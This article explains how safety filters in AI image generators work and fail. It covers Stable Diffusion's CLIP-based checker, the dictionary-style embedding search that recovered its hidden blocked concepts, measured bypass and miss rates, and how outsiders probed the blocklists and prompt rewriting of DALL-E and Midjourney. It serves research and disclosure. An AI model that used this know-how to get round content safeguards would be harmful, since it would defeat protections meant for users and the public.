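# Disclosed weaknesses in the safety filters of AI image generators, from Stable Diffusion's checker to hosted services

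## What is a safety filter in an image generator, and who controls it?

A text-to-image generator is a model that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Three of them became widely known in 2022: DALL-E 2 from the American company OpenAI, Midjourney from the company of the same name, and Stable Diffusion, which the company Stability AI released to the public that August. Use has since grown, and OpenAI alone counts about 4 billion pictures a week across its products, as CIOL reported in *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026).

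Image generators can produce pornography, gore and believable pictures of real people, so developers commonly add a safety filter, a component that blocks or alters a request or a picture because of its content. Companies differ in what they ban. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) reported in *SneakyPrompt*, a study of how robust these filters are, that at the time DALL-E 2 filtered 11 categories, including hate, harassment and self-harm, Midjourney blocked anything beyond an American PG-13 film rating, and Stable Diffusion screened for 17 concepts. They found no published classification of these filters, so they drew up their own.

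### From prompt to picture

*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) uses a harmless prompt, "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse", to explain how Stable Diffusion works. The same example can be used to explain most generators.

A text encoder first turns the words into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or picture so that similar contents get similar lists. The embedding then goes to the image model. In a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, the picture begins as random noise. The model removes a little of the noise at each step, and the text embedding steers every step towards an astronaut and a horse. For efficiency, Stable Diffusion does this work on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder expands the result at the end, according to *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022).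 Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time unless the user fixes that noise.

Hugging Face, whose Diffusers software many people use to run these models, describes such systems as assemblies of separate components. This makes it easy to add a filter, which can go between any two components or after the last one.

### CLIP and cosine similarity

Many filters compare embeddings, and OpenAI's CLIP made that comparison easy. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. It has one encoder for pictures and one for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. Training used batches of 32,768 pairs. In each batch, it adjusted the encoders so that a picture's embedding pointed in nearly the same direction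 as that of its own caption and away from those of all the other captions, which made more than a billion wrong pairings per batch. After training, the embedding of a horse photograph is close to that of the word "horse".

"Close" here has an exact meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings **a** and **b** is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ × ‖**b**‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

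Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how similarity is calculated. Suppose the text encoder gives (3, 4) for the word "horse" and the image encoder gives (4, 3) for the astronaut picture. The products add up to 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. A picture of a cow at (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.6. An empty beach at (4, −3) scores 0, because 12 − 12 = 0. Doubling the astronaut's numbers to (8, 6) would leave its score at 0.96, because similarity depends only on direction.

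To turn this into a filter, a developer needs a threshold. To ban pictures of horses, they could block every picture that scores above 0.8 against the word "horse". That would block the astronaut but not the cow or the beach. A threshold of 0.5 would block the cow as well.

Nobody had to collect or label pictures of horses for this, which is much of the method's appeal. Radford and colleagues showed that CLIP, given only the names of the categories, matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples. They also published the code and the trained model, so any developer could build a filter on CLIP, and any outsider could compute the same embeddings as the developer.

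### Four places for a filter

*Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025), a study of DALL-E's filters, identifies four points in the pipeline where a developer can put a check, three of them before the image model runs.

The simplest check is a blocklist, which rejects any prompt that contains a listed term. Villa and colleagues give "bloody" and "naked" as typical entries. Such a list would block harmless requests for a Bloody Mary or a naked mole-rat, and it misses banned ideas expressed in unlisted words. Developers therefore often add a classifier, a model that scores the whole text. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes both methods, with blocklists that draw on the company's experience with DALL-E 2 and a classifier that examines messages between the user and ChatGPT.

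DALL-E 3 also introduced prompt rewriting, in which a language model rewrites the user's text before the image model receives it. The main purpose was better pictures, since the image model works better with long descriptions than short ones. But rewriting also acts as a filter. The language model can refuse the request or return a milder description, in which case the image model never receives the user's own words. Villa and colleagues note that language models have some randomness in their output, so the system may refuse a prompt and then accept the same prompt a minute later. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, rewriting, blocklists and a check on the output together cut the generation of public figures to zero over 500 synthetic prompts. OpenAI chose the prompts, and because it tested the measures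 together, the effect of rewriting alone can't be determined from this result.

A third check measures how close the prompt's text embedding is to that of a banned phrase and blocks everything within a set distance, so it can catch a paraphrase that appears on no list. GuardT2I, a research system covered in the survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024), verifies prompts for Stable Diffusion from their text embeddings. All checks on the user's text, whether on its words or its embedding, are prompt filters.

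The last position is for an image filter, which checks the finished picture before the user gets it. It can catch banned content that the prompt gave no hint of, but the system has to generate the picture first. The filter may be a classifier that its developers trained on labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable pictures. Stable Diffusion's safety checker instead uses CLIP to compare the picture with 17 stored text embeddings. Yang and colleagues call this a "text-image-based" filter because it involves both text and image embeddings, but "image filter" fits better because the comparison doesn't use the user's prompt.

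Large companies now use several of these filters at once. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the version before the current one, describes a language model that first checks the request against policy. A second model then examines the text, any pictures the user has uploaded, and the output. OpenAI tested these filters on prompts its staff had designed to produce violations. With the larger of the two image models, 77.0% of the prompts led to an acceptable picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have given the user a violating picture.

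The results behind these averages differed widely by subject. For hateful content, 87.7% of the prompts ended in an acceptable picture and the filters stopped 11.9%. For sexual content, the filters stopped 89.1%, so blocking provided nearly all the protection on this test. These are OpenAI's own figures on a fixed set of prompts, and the company warns that the automatic labels may contain errors.

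### False positives and false negatives

A filter produces a false positive when it blocks an acceptable request or picture, for example by returning a black square instead of an astronaut on a horse. It produces a false negative when it lets banned content through.

Boykis got a false positive herself when she asked Stable Diffusion for a picture with dolphins and received a black image. She could not find out why, and could only guess that the picture's embedding was close to one of the 17 stored ones. In the filter's code she found a strictness setting, with a programmer's comment that a higher value makes the filter stronger but also more likely to block benign images.

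OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports the same trade-off for the image generation built into GPT-4o. OpenAI tested two configurations by replaying thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the safeguards. With filters on only the prompt and the output, the system avoided violating output 95.5% of the time and avoided wrongful refusals 94.1% of the time. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the first figure rose to 97.1% and the second fell to 85.6%. Ordinary users write very different prompts from people attacking the system, so these rates don't show how it performs in everyday use. Judging a filter requires both rates, because a change that improves one can worsen the other.

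### Whose machine runs the filter

A hosted generator runs on the company's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. DALL-E and Midjourney have always worked this way. Because the operator controls those servers, users can't turn off the filter or see its code. The operator can tighten a threshold or add a new check for all users at once. It can also look at patterns over time. To monitor for biological misuse, for instance, OpenAI combines automated systems with human reviewers and suspends some of the accounts they flag.

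Released weights are model parameters that a developer publishes for download, so that anyone can run and change the model. In 2022, running Stable Diffusion required only a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory, according to Boykis. CompVis, the Munich research group that publishes version 1.4 of the model on Hugging Face's site, keeps the safety checker in a separate folder among the model files. The accompanying documentation, in Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, describes the model as intended for use with the checker, but no server enforces this. The person who downloads the weights decides whether the filter runs and how strict it is, and the developer cannot tell what that person chose.

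This freedom also lets a programmer who builds a children's drawing app on released weights add stricter checks than the original developer supplied, provided that the developer has documented what the supplied filter covers. Rando and colleagues complained that in 2022 Stable Diffusion's developers had not documented this.

Control depends on where a given copy of the model runs. A company that offers Stable Diffusion through its own website is operating a hosted generator, so it has control over the requests its customers send, but not over copies on other people's computers.

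### Finding a flaw and reporting it

The same division affects how outsiders study a filter. Reverse-engineering means working out how a system operates from the system itself, without its designers' explanation. When the code is public, researchers can read the rule directly and run it as often as they like, though parts of it may still be obscure. According to Hugging Face's documentation for the safety checker, the concepts "are intentionally hidden" to make reverse-engineering less likely.

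Researchers cannot read the code of a hosted generator or inspect its text embeddings. They send prompts, usually paying for each attempt, and record what comes back, which Yang and colleagues describe as either a picture or a notice that the filter has blocked the request. DALL-E 3 also returned the rewritten prompt with the picture, and Villa and colleagues drew further conclusions from how long the system took to answer. These findings are inferences about the filter as it was during the test, and the operator may change it the following week.

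In software security, researchers who find a flaw customarily follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report it privately to the developer and allow time for a repair before making it public. The security company Mindgard gives a recent timeline in *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). Its staff found a weakness in ChatGPT's image safeguards on January 1, 2026, reported it to OpenAI on January 28, and published 22 days later, on February 19.

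The custom is based on the assumption that a developer who hears of a flaw can fix it for the product's users. The operator of a hosted generator can do that on its own servers. A developer who has released a model's weights can publish a better filter, but each person with a copy has to choose to install it.

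## How does Stable Diffusion's safety checker decide what to block?

The 17 stored embeddings in Stable Diffusion's safety checker are called sensitive concepts. The developers published the checker's code in 2022 with almost no explanation, so Rando and colleagues read the code to work out its rule for blocking images. They presented their analysis that year at a NeurIPS conference workshop on machine learning safety.

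### The comparison with 17 concepts

Stable Diffusion's own generation script runs the safety checker directly after the decoder produces a full-size picture. Patrick Esser added this step in *Merge branch 'add_safety_checker'*. The script gives the checker only the picture, so the wording of the prompt doesn't directly affect its decision.

The software first rescales the picture's pixel values so that their average and spread resemble those in CLIP's training data. CLIP's image encoder then turns the picture into an embedding of 768 numbers, and the checker calculates the cosine similarity between this embedding and each of the 17 sensitive concepts. Hugging Face's *safety checker*, an early copy of the program file, shows what happens next. For each concept, the checker calculates

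score = similarity − threshold + adjustment

and rounds the result to three decimal places. The adjustment is normally 0. If any of the 17 scores is above 0, the checker sets every pixel to black.

Each concept has its own threshold, but the values are close together. Rando and colleagues list nine concepts at 0.19, five at 0.21, and one each at 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22.

These numbers look very low for a match. A similarity of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees, so an image can trigger the filter even when its embedding is almost at right angles to the concept's. This can happen because CLIP was trained only to give the right caption a higher similarity than the wrong ones, not a similarity near 1. Developers therefore have to find by trial which similarity indicates a match. Hugging Face calls the values "hand-engineered".

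The same documentation says the checker compares the "class probability" of harmful concepts, which is misleading because the code doesn't calculate any probability. A similarity of 0.19 to a sexual concept doesn't mean the picture has a 19% chance of being sexual.

The checker blacks out a picture that exceeds any one of the 17 thresholds, even if it does so by only 0.001 and is far below the other 16. Near misses don't add up, so a picture that falls 0.001 short of all 17 passes.

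The program keeps a score for every concept while it runs, but it returns only the picture and a yes-or-no verdict, with a warning that suggests trying another prompt or another seed (the number that fixes the starting noise), so Boykis could not find out which concept her dolphins had matched. Rando and colleagues published an online notebook that runs the filter on any picture and shows the matching concepts.

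### The special-care concepts

Before making these 17 comparisons, the checker compares the picture with three other stored embeddings, which the code calls "special care" concepts. All three stand for depictions of children, and their thresholds are 0.19, 0.20 and 0.22. A match with one of them raises the adjustment from 0 to 0.01, which has the same effect as lowering the other 17 thresholds by 0.01, but it doesn't block the picture by itself.

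Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.185 to a sensitive concept whose threshold is 0.19. Without a special-care match, its score is 0.185 − 0.19 = −0.005, and the picture passes. A match adds 0.01, which raises the score to 0.005, and the checker blacks out the picture. The match in effect lowers the threshold to 0.18, so a picture with a similarity of 0.175 would still pass.

The rule therefore changes the verdict only for pictures within 0.01 of a threshold, a band a little over half a degree wide. Matching two or three of the special-care concepts has no further effect, because the code sets the adjustment to 0.01 rather than adding 0.01 for each match. Rando and colleagues thought a stricter level for such pictures was sensible but called this version "quite simplistic".

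The adjustment is also the strictness setting that Boykis found in the code. Raising it by hand can make the filter weaker for pictures that resemble a special-care concept than for all others, which is the opposite of the rule's purpose. For example, if a programmer starts the adjustment at 0.02, a special-care match resets it to 0.01. Someone tightening the filter for a children's app would have to read the code closely to notice this.

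### An error in the published pseudocode

Rando and colleagues also give the rule as pseudocode, a plain-language version of a program, in an appendix to their paper, but they mistakenly reverse the special-care step. Their pseudocode sets the adjustment to 0 when the picture matches a special-care concept and to 0.01 when it does not.

A filter built exactly as the appendix describes would be stricter with pictures that did not resemble children. In the example above, it would block the picture with a similarity of 0.185 if there was no special-care match and pass it if there was one. The pseudocode also resets the adjustment for each of the three concepts, so only the last comparison would count.

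In the actual program, the adjustment starts at 0 and changes to 0.01 only after a match. The early copy of the file, the code that Boykis quoted in 2022, and Hugging Face's later *safety checker* (2023) all have this order. The 2023 version also contains a second form of the rule for ONNX, a format for moving models between programs, and that form also adds 0.01 only after a match. The main text of the paper describes the rule correctly, so the error matters mostly to people who rebuild the checker from the appendix.

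### How the checker was released

Stability AI began releasing Stable Diffusion to researchers, ahead of the public, with its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* on August 10, 2022. The company wrote that more than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day, and it did not mention a safety filter. ActuIA, an AI news site, reported that about 1,000 researchers would get access. On August 18, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* still described the model as lacking the filters that kept DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures or highly toxic content.

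According to Rando and colleagues, the developers added the checker three days before the public release on August 22, which would be August 19. The file history in CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* (2022) shows that the checker's weights were added to the model's folder on August 20. The public release came only 12 days after the announcement to researchers, and those with early access had almost no time to test the filter before everyone else received it.

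In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI introduced the checker as an "AI-based Safety Classifier included by default" and said its parameters "can be readily adjusted". The company said the checker was meant to remove pictures the user might not want. This is a more modest aim than stopping a user who does want them, and it suits a filter that runs on the user's own machine. The post did not list the checker's concepts or thresholds.

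The safety checker's code doesn't list the concepts it blocks. It reserves space for 17 sensitive and three special-care embeddings, which it fills with ones until the real values are loaded from the weights file. The 20 embeddings contain 15,360 numbers in total. Neither the code nor the weights file gives the words that the developers encoded to produce them, so a programmer could run the filter on any picture but could not look up what it was meant to block.

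Hugging Face (2022) did not add a short outline of the checker to the page describing the main model until August 30. In the discussion of that change, a user asked Hugging Face for at least broad hints of what the filter detected besides nudity. The user wrote that people might want to be sure it stopped certain things, or to know if it was hiding too much.

In September, the checker still had no model card, the document where developers usually describe a model's purpose, testing and failures. It got one on November 25, after Rando and colleagues had published their analysis, according to the file history in CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* (2022). CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* names CLIP as the parent model and describes the purpose as detecting unsafe images. The entries for training data, testing and results contain only the words "More information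 needed", and the card lists no concepts or thresholds.

Some later versions of Stable Diffusion came without the checker. Developers who want it have to add it themselves, according to two threads on Hugging Face's forum, *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?* and *SDXL Safety Checker*.

### Why the checker blocks harmless pictures

The checker measures only how similar a picture's embedding is to those of certain words, with no separate test for nudity. CLIP learned its associations from captions on the internet, so if a person, object or style often appeared near sexual language there, a harmless picture of it may score higher than its content justifies. The low thresholds leave little room for such errors. The checker makes 17 comparisons and blacks out the picture if any one score exceeds its threshold, so a single misleading association can be enough.

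Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit and repeated the request with different seeds. The checker blocked 8 of the 15 pictures, although the request was not sexual. When they replaced Trump's name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman", the checker blocked none of the pictures.

The researchers changed only the subject, so the pool and the swimsuit can't explain the blocked pictures on their own. They found that CLIP places pictures of Trump close to one of the 17 concepts, a general term for unsafe content. All the blocked examples they show exceeded that concept's threshold, and some were also close to two other concepts. They concluded that unexpected associations in CLIP can make a filter unfair by making it flag acceptable pictures of some people far more often than those of others.

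The test was small, and the paper does not give the number of attempts for each comparison subject. If it was also 15, and the subject made no difference, the chance that all eight blocked pictures would be of Trump and none of a given comparison subject would be about 1 in 900, so the difference is probably real. But the researchers noticed this case by chance before examining it, and they did not evaluate the checker exhaustively. The 8 in 15 result shows that the checker can fail badly on a particular subject, but it can't be used to estimate how often the checker blocks harmless pictures in general.

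They also tested abstract images that Twitter user Hannu Töyrylä had shared. Two of these matched a special-care concept and were close to one or more of the sensitive concepts, although neither showed a child or a naked body. A false special-care match makes a block more likely because it lowers the similarity thresholds for the sensitive concepts.

How much these errors matter depends on what the filter is for. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) studies a method for reducing inappropriate content in generated pictures. To count such pictures, the researchers used other classifiers, including one that detects nudity, because of the "high false positive rate" of Stable Diffusion's own checker. They still considered the checker suitable for warning users and hiding possibly inappropriate pictures. A user who gets a black square can try another seed, but in a study every wrongly blocked picture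 would inflate the count.

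## How were the hidden concepts recovered, and what did they reveal?

The safety checker's weights file stores the concepts as CLIP embeddings, which can't be read directly because CLIP has no decoder that turns an embedding back into words. But CLIP encodes text quickly and always gives the same text the same embedding, so anyone who can guess a concept can test the guess by encoding it and comparing the result with the stored embedding. In 2022, Rando and colleagues recovered nearly the whole list this way.

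### Why the embeddings did not hide the words

The method comes from password guessing. A well-designed website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. The hash is a string of characters computed from the password with a fixed formula that nobody can run backwards. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the hashes can't read the passwords, but can hash every word in a dictionary and look for matches, which is called a dictionary attack. It finds a password like "sunshine" almost at once but fails against a long random one because the dictionary doesn't contain it.

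The checker's concepts were like weak passwords. Because the filter was meant to block explicit pictures, it was reasonable to guess that its developers had encoded short English words or phrases, mostly about things they wanted to block. Rando and colleagues say the concepts had low entropy, meaning that there were few enough plausible candidates to try them all. They add that this would have made the attack easy even if CLIP were a cryptographic hash.

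A dictionary attack also requires the formula that produced the hashes. Here the formula was CLIP's text encoder, which OpenAI had published. The checker's documentation did not list which version of CLIP it used, but the researchers found this in a proposed change to Hugging Face's code that the maintainers had not merged.

CLIP also made the hidden concepts easier to guess than a cryptographic hash would have. If a password is "sunshine" and a thief tries "sunshina", the two hashes look nothing alike, so the thief can't tell that the guess was only one letter off. With CLIP, a wrong guess on the right subject gets a high score, so a researcher can search for related words.

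The developers could not have removed this weakness and kept the same kind of filter, because such a filter works only if related content has similar embeddings. A cryptographic hash of each word would have hidden when a guess was close, but the checker could not have compared an image with a hash.

### The search

Rando and colleagues combined five lists: the 10,000 most common English words, two collections of offensive terms, a list of body parts, and the names of all Reddit forums with more than 50,000 users. They ran the entries through the text encoder and calculated each one's cosine similarity to the stored embeddings. A similarity of 1 meant they had found the concept. The computation took about a minute on one professional graphics card, which they said most cloud providers rented for less than a dollar.

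Some concepts were two-word phrases, which a list of single words could not match exactly. For these, the researchers guessed the phrase from the ten single words with the highest similarity. Ten words give only 100 two-word combinations, while the full list of 10,000 words gives 100 million, which would take about a week to test at 10,000 candidates a minute.

The search recovered 15 of the 17 sensitive concepts exactly, and its best guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. It also recovered two of the three special-care concepts exactly, and its best guess for the third had a similarity of 0.94. Special-care concepts make the filter slightly stricter.

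These scores measure the similarity between two texts, so they aren't comparable with the checker's own thresholds, which apply to the similarity between a picture and a text. A score of 0.19 can be enough to block a picture, but CLIP usually gives two texts on the same subject a much higher score than that. Encoding the right words with the right encoder gives 1, apart from rounding, so a score of 0.93 shows that the guess is close in meaning but that at least part of the wording is wrong.

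### The LAION file

After Rando and colleagues released their paper, they learned that the concepts were already online in plain text. The list was in a settings file belonging to LAION, an organisation that publishes large collections of captioned pictures for training AI models. LAION kept the file with the code for a detector of explicit images. Stable Diffusion's documentation did not link to the file, which contained no explanation of how the words were used. When a user asked the developers what the hidden concepts were, they did not mention the file.

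A similarity of 1 was already strong proof for the 15 exact matches, so the LAION file was more useful for checking the three guesses. One guess lacked only an adjective, and another used a near-synonym of the right one. For the third, which had a similarity of 0.93, the researchers had guessed a phrase for a naked person, but the file showed that the concept referred to a child.

One of the 17 main concepts covered sexual pictures of children, so the checker could block such a picture on that ground alone. From the first version of the list, it had seemed that the checker had no separate rule for these pictures, only the small special-care adjustment. Rando and colleagues had called their two inexact guesses "near-perfect" matches, but the guesses were close only numerically, not in meaning.

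The file lists five special concepts, while Stable Diffusion's checker uses three, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The file is therefore not an exact record of the checker's settings. The evidence linking the two is the close match between their words.

### What the list covered

All 17 concepts that the checker compares images against concern nudity or sex. Six are names of body parts, four refer to sex or pornography, three describe nudity, and four are general labels for adult or unsafe material. The concepts overlap a lot, with four of the six body-part terms concerning breasts or nipples, so the 17 comparisons cover fewer than 17 distinct subjects.

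None of the concepts names violence, gore, self-harm or hatred. When Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of killings and injuries, the checker blocked none of them. The general labels could have caught some of the bloody ones, since people also use such labels for shocking material. The checker also allowed disturbing pictures of starvation and realistic pictures of public figures in absurd situations.

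Violent pictures of children also passed the filter. The special-care rule didn't block them because it only makes the filter stricter about the 17 sexual concepts.

The researchers gave examples of violent pictures that passed the filter but did not measure how often such pictures passed. The list of concepts makes the result easy to understand, because the checker had no stored embedding of violence to compare the pictures with. Stricter thresholds would mostly have blocked more pictures that resembled nudity.

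A programmer building a children's drawing app on Stable Diffusion in September 2022 would therefore have needed a second filter for violence, but nothing in the documentation indicated this.

### How a whole-picture embedding can miss a detail

Some sexual pictures also passed, even though the list covered them. Rando and colleagues attribute this to the checker's use of a single embedding for the entire picture. Everything in the scene affects that embedding, so if explicit content is only one of many things in the picture, the embedding may not be similar enough to the stored concept to reach the threshold.

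The imaginary horse filter, with its threshold of 0.8 against the word "horse" at (3, 4), blocked the astronaut picture at (4, 3). Now suppose that another picture shows the same horse and rider on the empty beach, which was at (4, −3), and that its embedding is simply the sum of the two, (8, 0). Its similarity to "horse" is

(3 × 8 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 8) = 24/40 = 0.6

and the filter lets it through, although the horse is still plainly visible. CLIP doesn't literally add up the parts of a picture, but its embedding also has to represent all of them at once.

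By contrast, a human moderator who has to keep horses out of a collection would reject a picture with one horse in it, however much beach there is. Rando and colleagues suggested that a filter could come closer to this by dividing the picture into parts and checking each one separately. They also suggested retraining a model like CLIP to give explicit content more weight, but they did not test either idea. Checking parts separately would require more computation, and each additional comparison could block something harmless by mistake.

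### The 50% and 23.51% figures

Rando and colleagues reported that one of their prompts produced explicit content that passed the checker around 50% of the time, but they did not say how many attempts this figure was based on. They wrote the prompt to demonstrate the weakness, and it was the only one for which they gave a rate.

Yang and colleagues later tried the example prompts from that paper against the same checker. They measured a bypass rate of 33.30% when they used the examples once and 23.51% when they used them five times. They contrasted the lower figure with the higher rates of their own automated method.

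Quoting 50% as the checker's general failure rate therefore overstates the evidence. That figure comes from one prompt, and a test with several prompts of the same kind gave about half that rate, 23.51%. The lower figure isn't a reliable general rate either, because Yang and colleagues said they had too few examples to calculate a score for picture quality, and they did not give the counts behind their percentages. Rando and colleagues had listed three sexual examples in their appendix. One success in three would give 33.3%, but no number of successes in 15 attempts gives 23.51%, so that figure must have been calculated in some other way.

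A bypass rate also differs from a filter's miss rate. Yang and colleagues divided successful bypasses by total queries, and counted a bypass only if the picture still had the banned content. If 100 prompts produce 60 explicit pictures and 40 harmless ones, and the filter lets through 24 of the explicit ones, the bypass rate is 24% but the miss rate is 40% (24 of 60). Measuring the miss rate requires a set of pictures that people have already labelled as safe or unsafe.

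### Later tests on labelled pictures

*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), an open red-teaming study in which people looked for ways to make a system produce harmful output, reports one such test. The safety checker flagged only 40% of the pictures that people had marked as unsafe. The researchers noted that the checker focuses on sexual content and is likely to miss violence and harmful stereotypes. The 60% it missed therefore includes both sexual pictures it failed to recognise and pictures of subjects it was never set up to detect.

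Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) separated these problems in *UnsafeBench*. They collected about 10,000 images from the web and an online gallery of AI-generated images, and labelled them by hand in 11 categories of unsafe content. Before testing each classifier, they judged which categories it covered, so they scored the safety checker only on the sexual category.

Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of blocked pictures that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe pictures that the filter blocks:

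F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The checker's overall F1 score was 0.785, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.833 on real pictures and 0.727 on AI-generated ones, so it did worse on the kind of picture it was meant to check. These scores only put an upper limit on the share of unsafe pictures it missed. If every picture it blocked was truly unsafe, a score of 0.727 means it caught about 57% of the AI-generated sexual pictures and missed about 43%. If it also blocked some safe pictures, it must have missed fewer unsafe ones to get the same score. For real pictures, the limit is about 29%.

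The checker did fairly well compared with other filters of its time. It scored highest on sexual pictures overall among the four conventional classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested on them, ahead of NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, at 0.624. GPT-4V, a much larger and slower general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 0.847. The labels were partly a matter of opinion, as the annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

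Qu and colleagues also looked at the sexual pictures that the checker and two similar classifiers had missed. Many of the AI-generated ones showed nudity in an artistic style or were grids of several small pictures. The grids fit the explanation about whole-picture embeddings, since each small picture contributes only part of the embedding. But the researchers used other classifiers in their separate experiment on the effects of style and layout, so this explanation remains unconfirmed for the safety checker.

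*Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025), a paper on attacks that use manipulated input pictures, reports a much lower miss rate. The checker missed at most 6% of the nude pictures, while NudeNet missed between 4.4% and 14.4%. The researchers used both filters to judge whether their attacks had worked, and examined the error rates to check that method. Their pictures came from attacks designed to produce nudity, so the 6% figure can't be generalized to the varied pictures that ordinary users make. The checker also wrongly flagged a noticeable share of harmless pictures from one generator with poor-quality output.

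The most recent test used newer generators. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared three classifiers to choose one for counting unsafe pictures from seven models. Two people labelled a random sample of 400 generated pictures and settled their disagreements by discussion. The safety checker matched the final labels for 59.0% of the pictures. A classifier from an earlier study, *Unsafe Diffusion*, matched 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API, a hosted service that checks content, matched 89.2%. Leng and colleagues chose OpenAI's service for the rest of their work.

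The 164 disagreements include both missed pictures and false alarms, so an agreement of 59.0% doesn't mean that the checker missed 41% of the unsafe pictures. Even a filter that blocked nothing would agree with people about every safe picture. The prompts behind the sample covered violent, disturbing, hateful and political content as well as sex, so the checker was again tested on subjects that were not on its list. The result therefore shows little about how well the checker detects nudity, but it is good evidence that the checker is a poor choice for measuring unsafe content in general.

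The studies therefore don't support a single error rate. When nudity was the only subject, the checker missed between a few percent and 43% of the AI-generated pictures. The 43% is the highest miss rate consistent with the *UnsafeBench* score. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, which included other kinds of harm, the checker missed well over half.

Comparing the old checker with newer filters is also difficult. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) reports that Google's newer image classifier has an F1 score of 64.2% on the sexual pictures in *UnsafeBench*, below the 78.5% that Qu and colleagues measured for the 2022 checker. But *KidsNanny* (2026), a paper on a moderation system for child safety, reports a score of 76.68% for the same Google model on 1,054 of the benchmark's sexual pictures. *KidsNanny* suggests that the threshold, the instructions given to the model or the choice of test pictures may explain the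 difference. Because the two scores for the Google model differ by more than 12 percentage points, they don't reliably show that the older filter is better.

Newer moderation systems check for violence but still miss much of it. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compared three of them with human labels on AI-generated pictures. OpenAI's system caught 68.6% of the violent pictures, Amazon's Rekognition 63.4% and Google's ShieldGemma 37.2%. Adding a few words about violence to the 2022 list would have let the checker test for it, but these results suggest that many violent pictures would still have passed.

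## How can outsiders learn how a hosted generator filters requests?

Users of a hosted generator can't read its code. They can observe only the picture or refusal they get, any text that comes with it, and how long it takes to arrive. In 2022 and 2023, users and journalists worked out parts of several filters from the pictures and refusals. Villa and colleagues later tested DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 systematically, measured the waiting times as well, and drew a diagram of where the filters probably were.

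### Odd pictures and refusal messages

In 2022, Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked DALL-E 2 for "a person holding a sign that says", leaving the sentence unfinished, and got a picture of a Black woman holding a sign with the word "BLACK". Two similar requests for pixel art produced a sign reading "FEMALE" and a caption reading "BLACK MALE", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). OpenAI's software had probably added words to the end of his prompts, and the image model had drawn them on the sign. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that generated pictures rarely contained readable text unless it was in the prompt.

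OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique "applied at the system level" when a prompt mentions a person but no race or gender, without explaining how it works. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. A spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to such prompts, weighted by the world's population. The magazine asked for access to DALL-E 2 to run its own tests, but OpenAI declined.

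These additions didn't block anything, but they showed that the image model did not always receive the text the user typed. Tech Policy Press' *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”* points out that any service built on OpenAI's programming interface can also add hidden instructions that alter a request. Someone who tests a children's drawing app that uses a hosted generator may therefore be unable to tell whether the app's programmer or the generator's operator changed the prompt.

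The wording of a refusal can also reveal how a service filters requests. In The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023), Debbie Nathan describes asking DALL-E 2 and Midjourney for a picture of abortion pills in the style of Matisse. Both refused. DALL-E 2 displayed only a message that the request might not follow its content policy, which could have come from any kind of filter. Midjourney's message was that the word "abortion" was banned, so she learned that it had a blocklist and that "abortion" was on it.

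Nathan then tried pairs of similar words. Midjourney drew a stethoscope but blocked requests for a speculum, an instrument doctors use to examine women. Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst, had already encountered the same list when she wanted a picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ. She found that Midjourney blocked "cervix" and "uterine" but accepted "liver" and "kidney". All these words are medical, so the list can't have been aimed at medicine in general. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that blocking words in this way produces "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives".

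Outsiders can also try the same word on several generators. The Decoder's *China's Baidu blocks political content for its image AI* includes such a comparison. DALL-E 2 refused "Angela Merkel" and "Joe Biden". Midjourney drew both politicians but rejected "Jinping", from the name of China's president, as a banned word. Both generators accepted "Tian'anmen Square". The two companies had evidently set their own rules on politicians.

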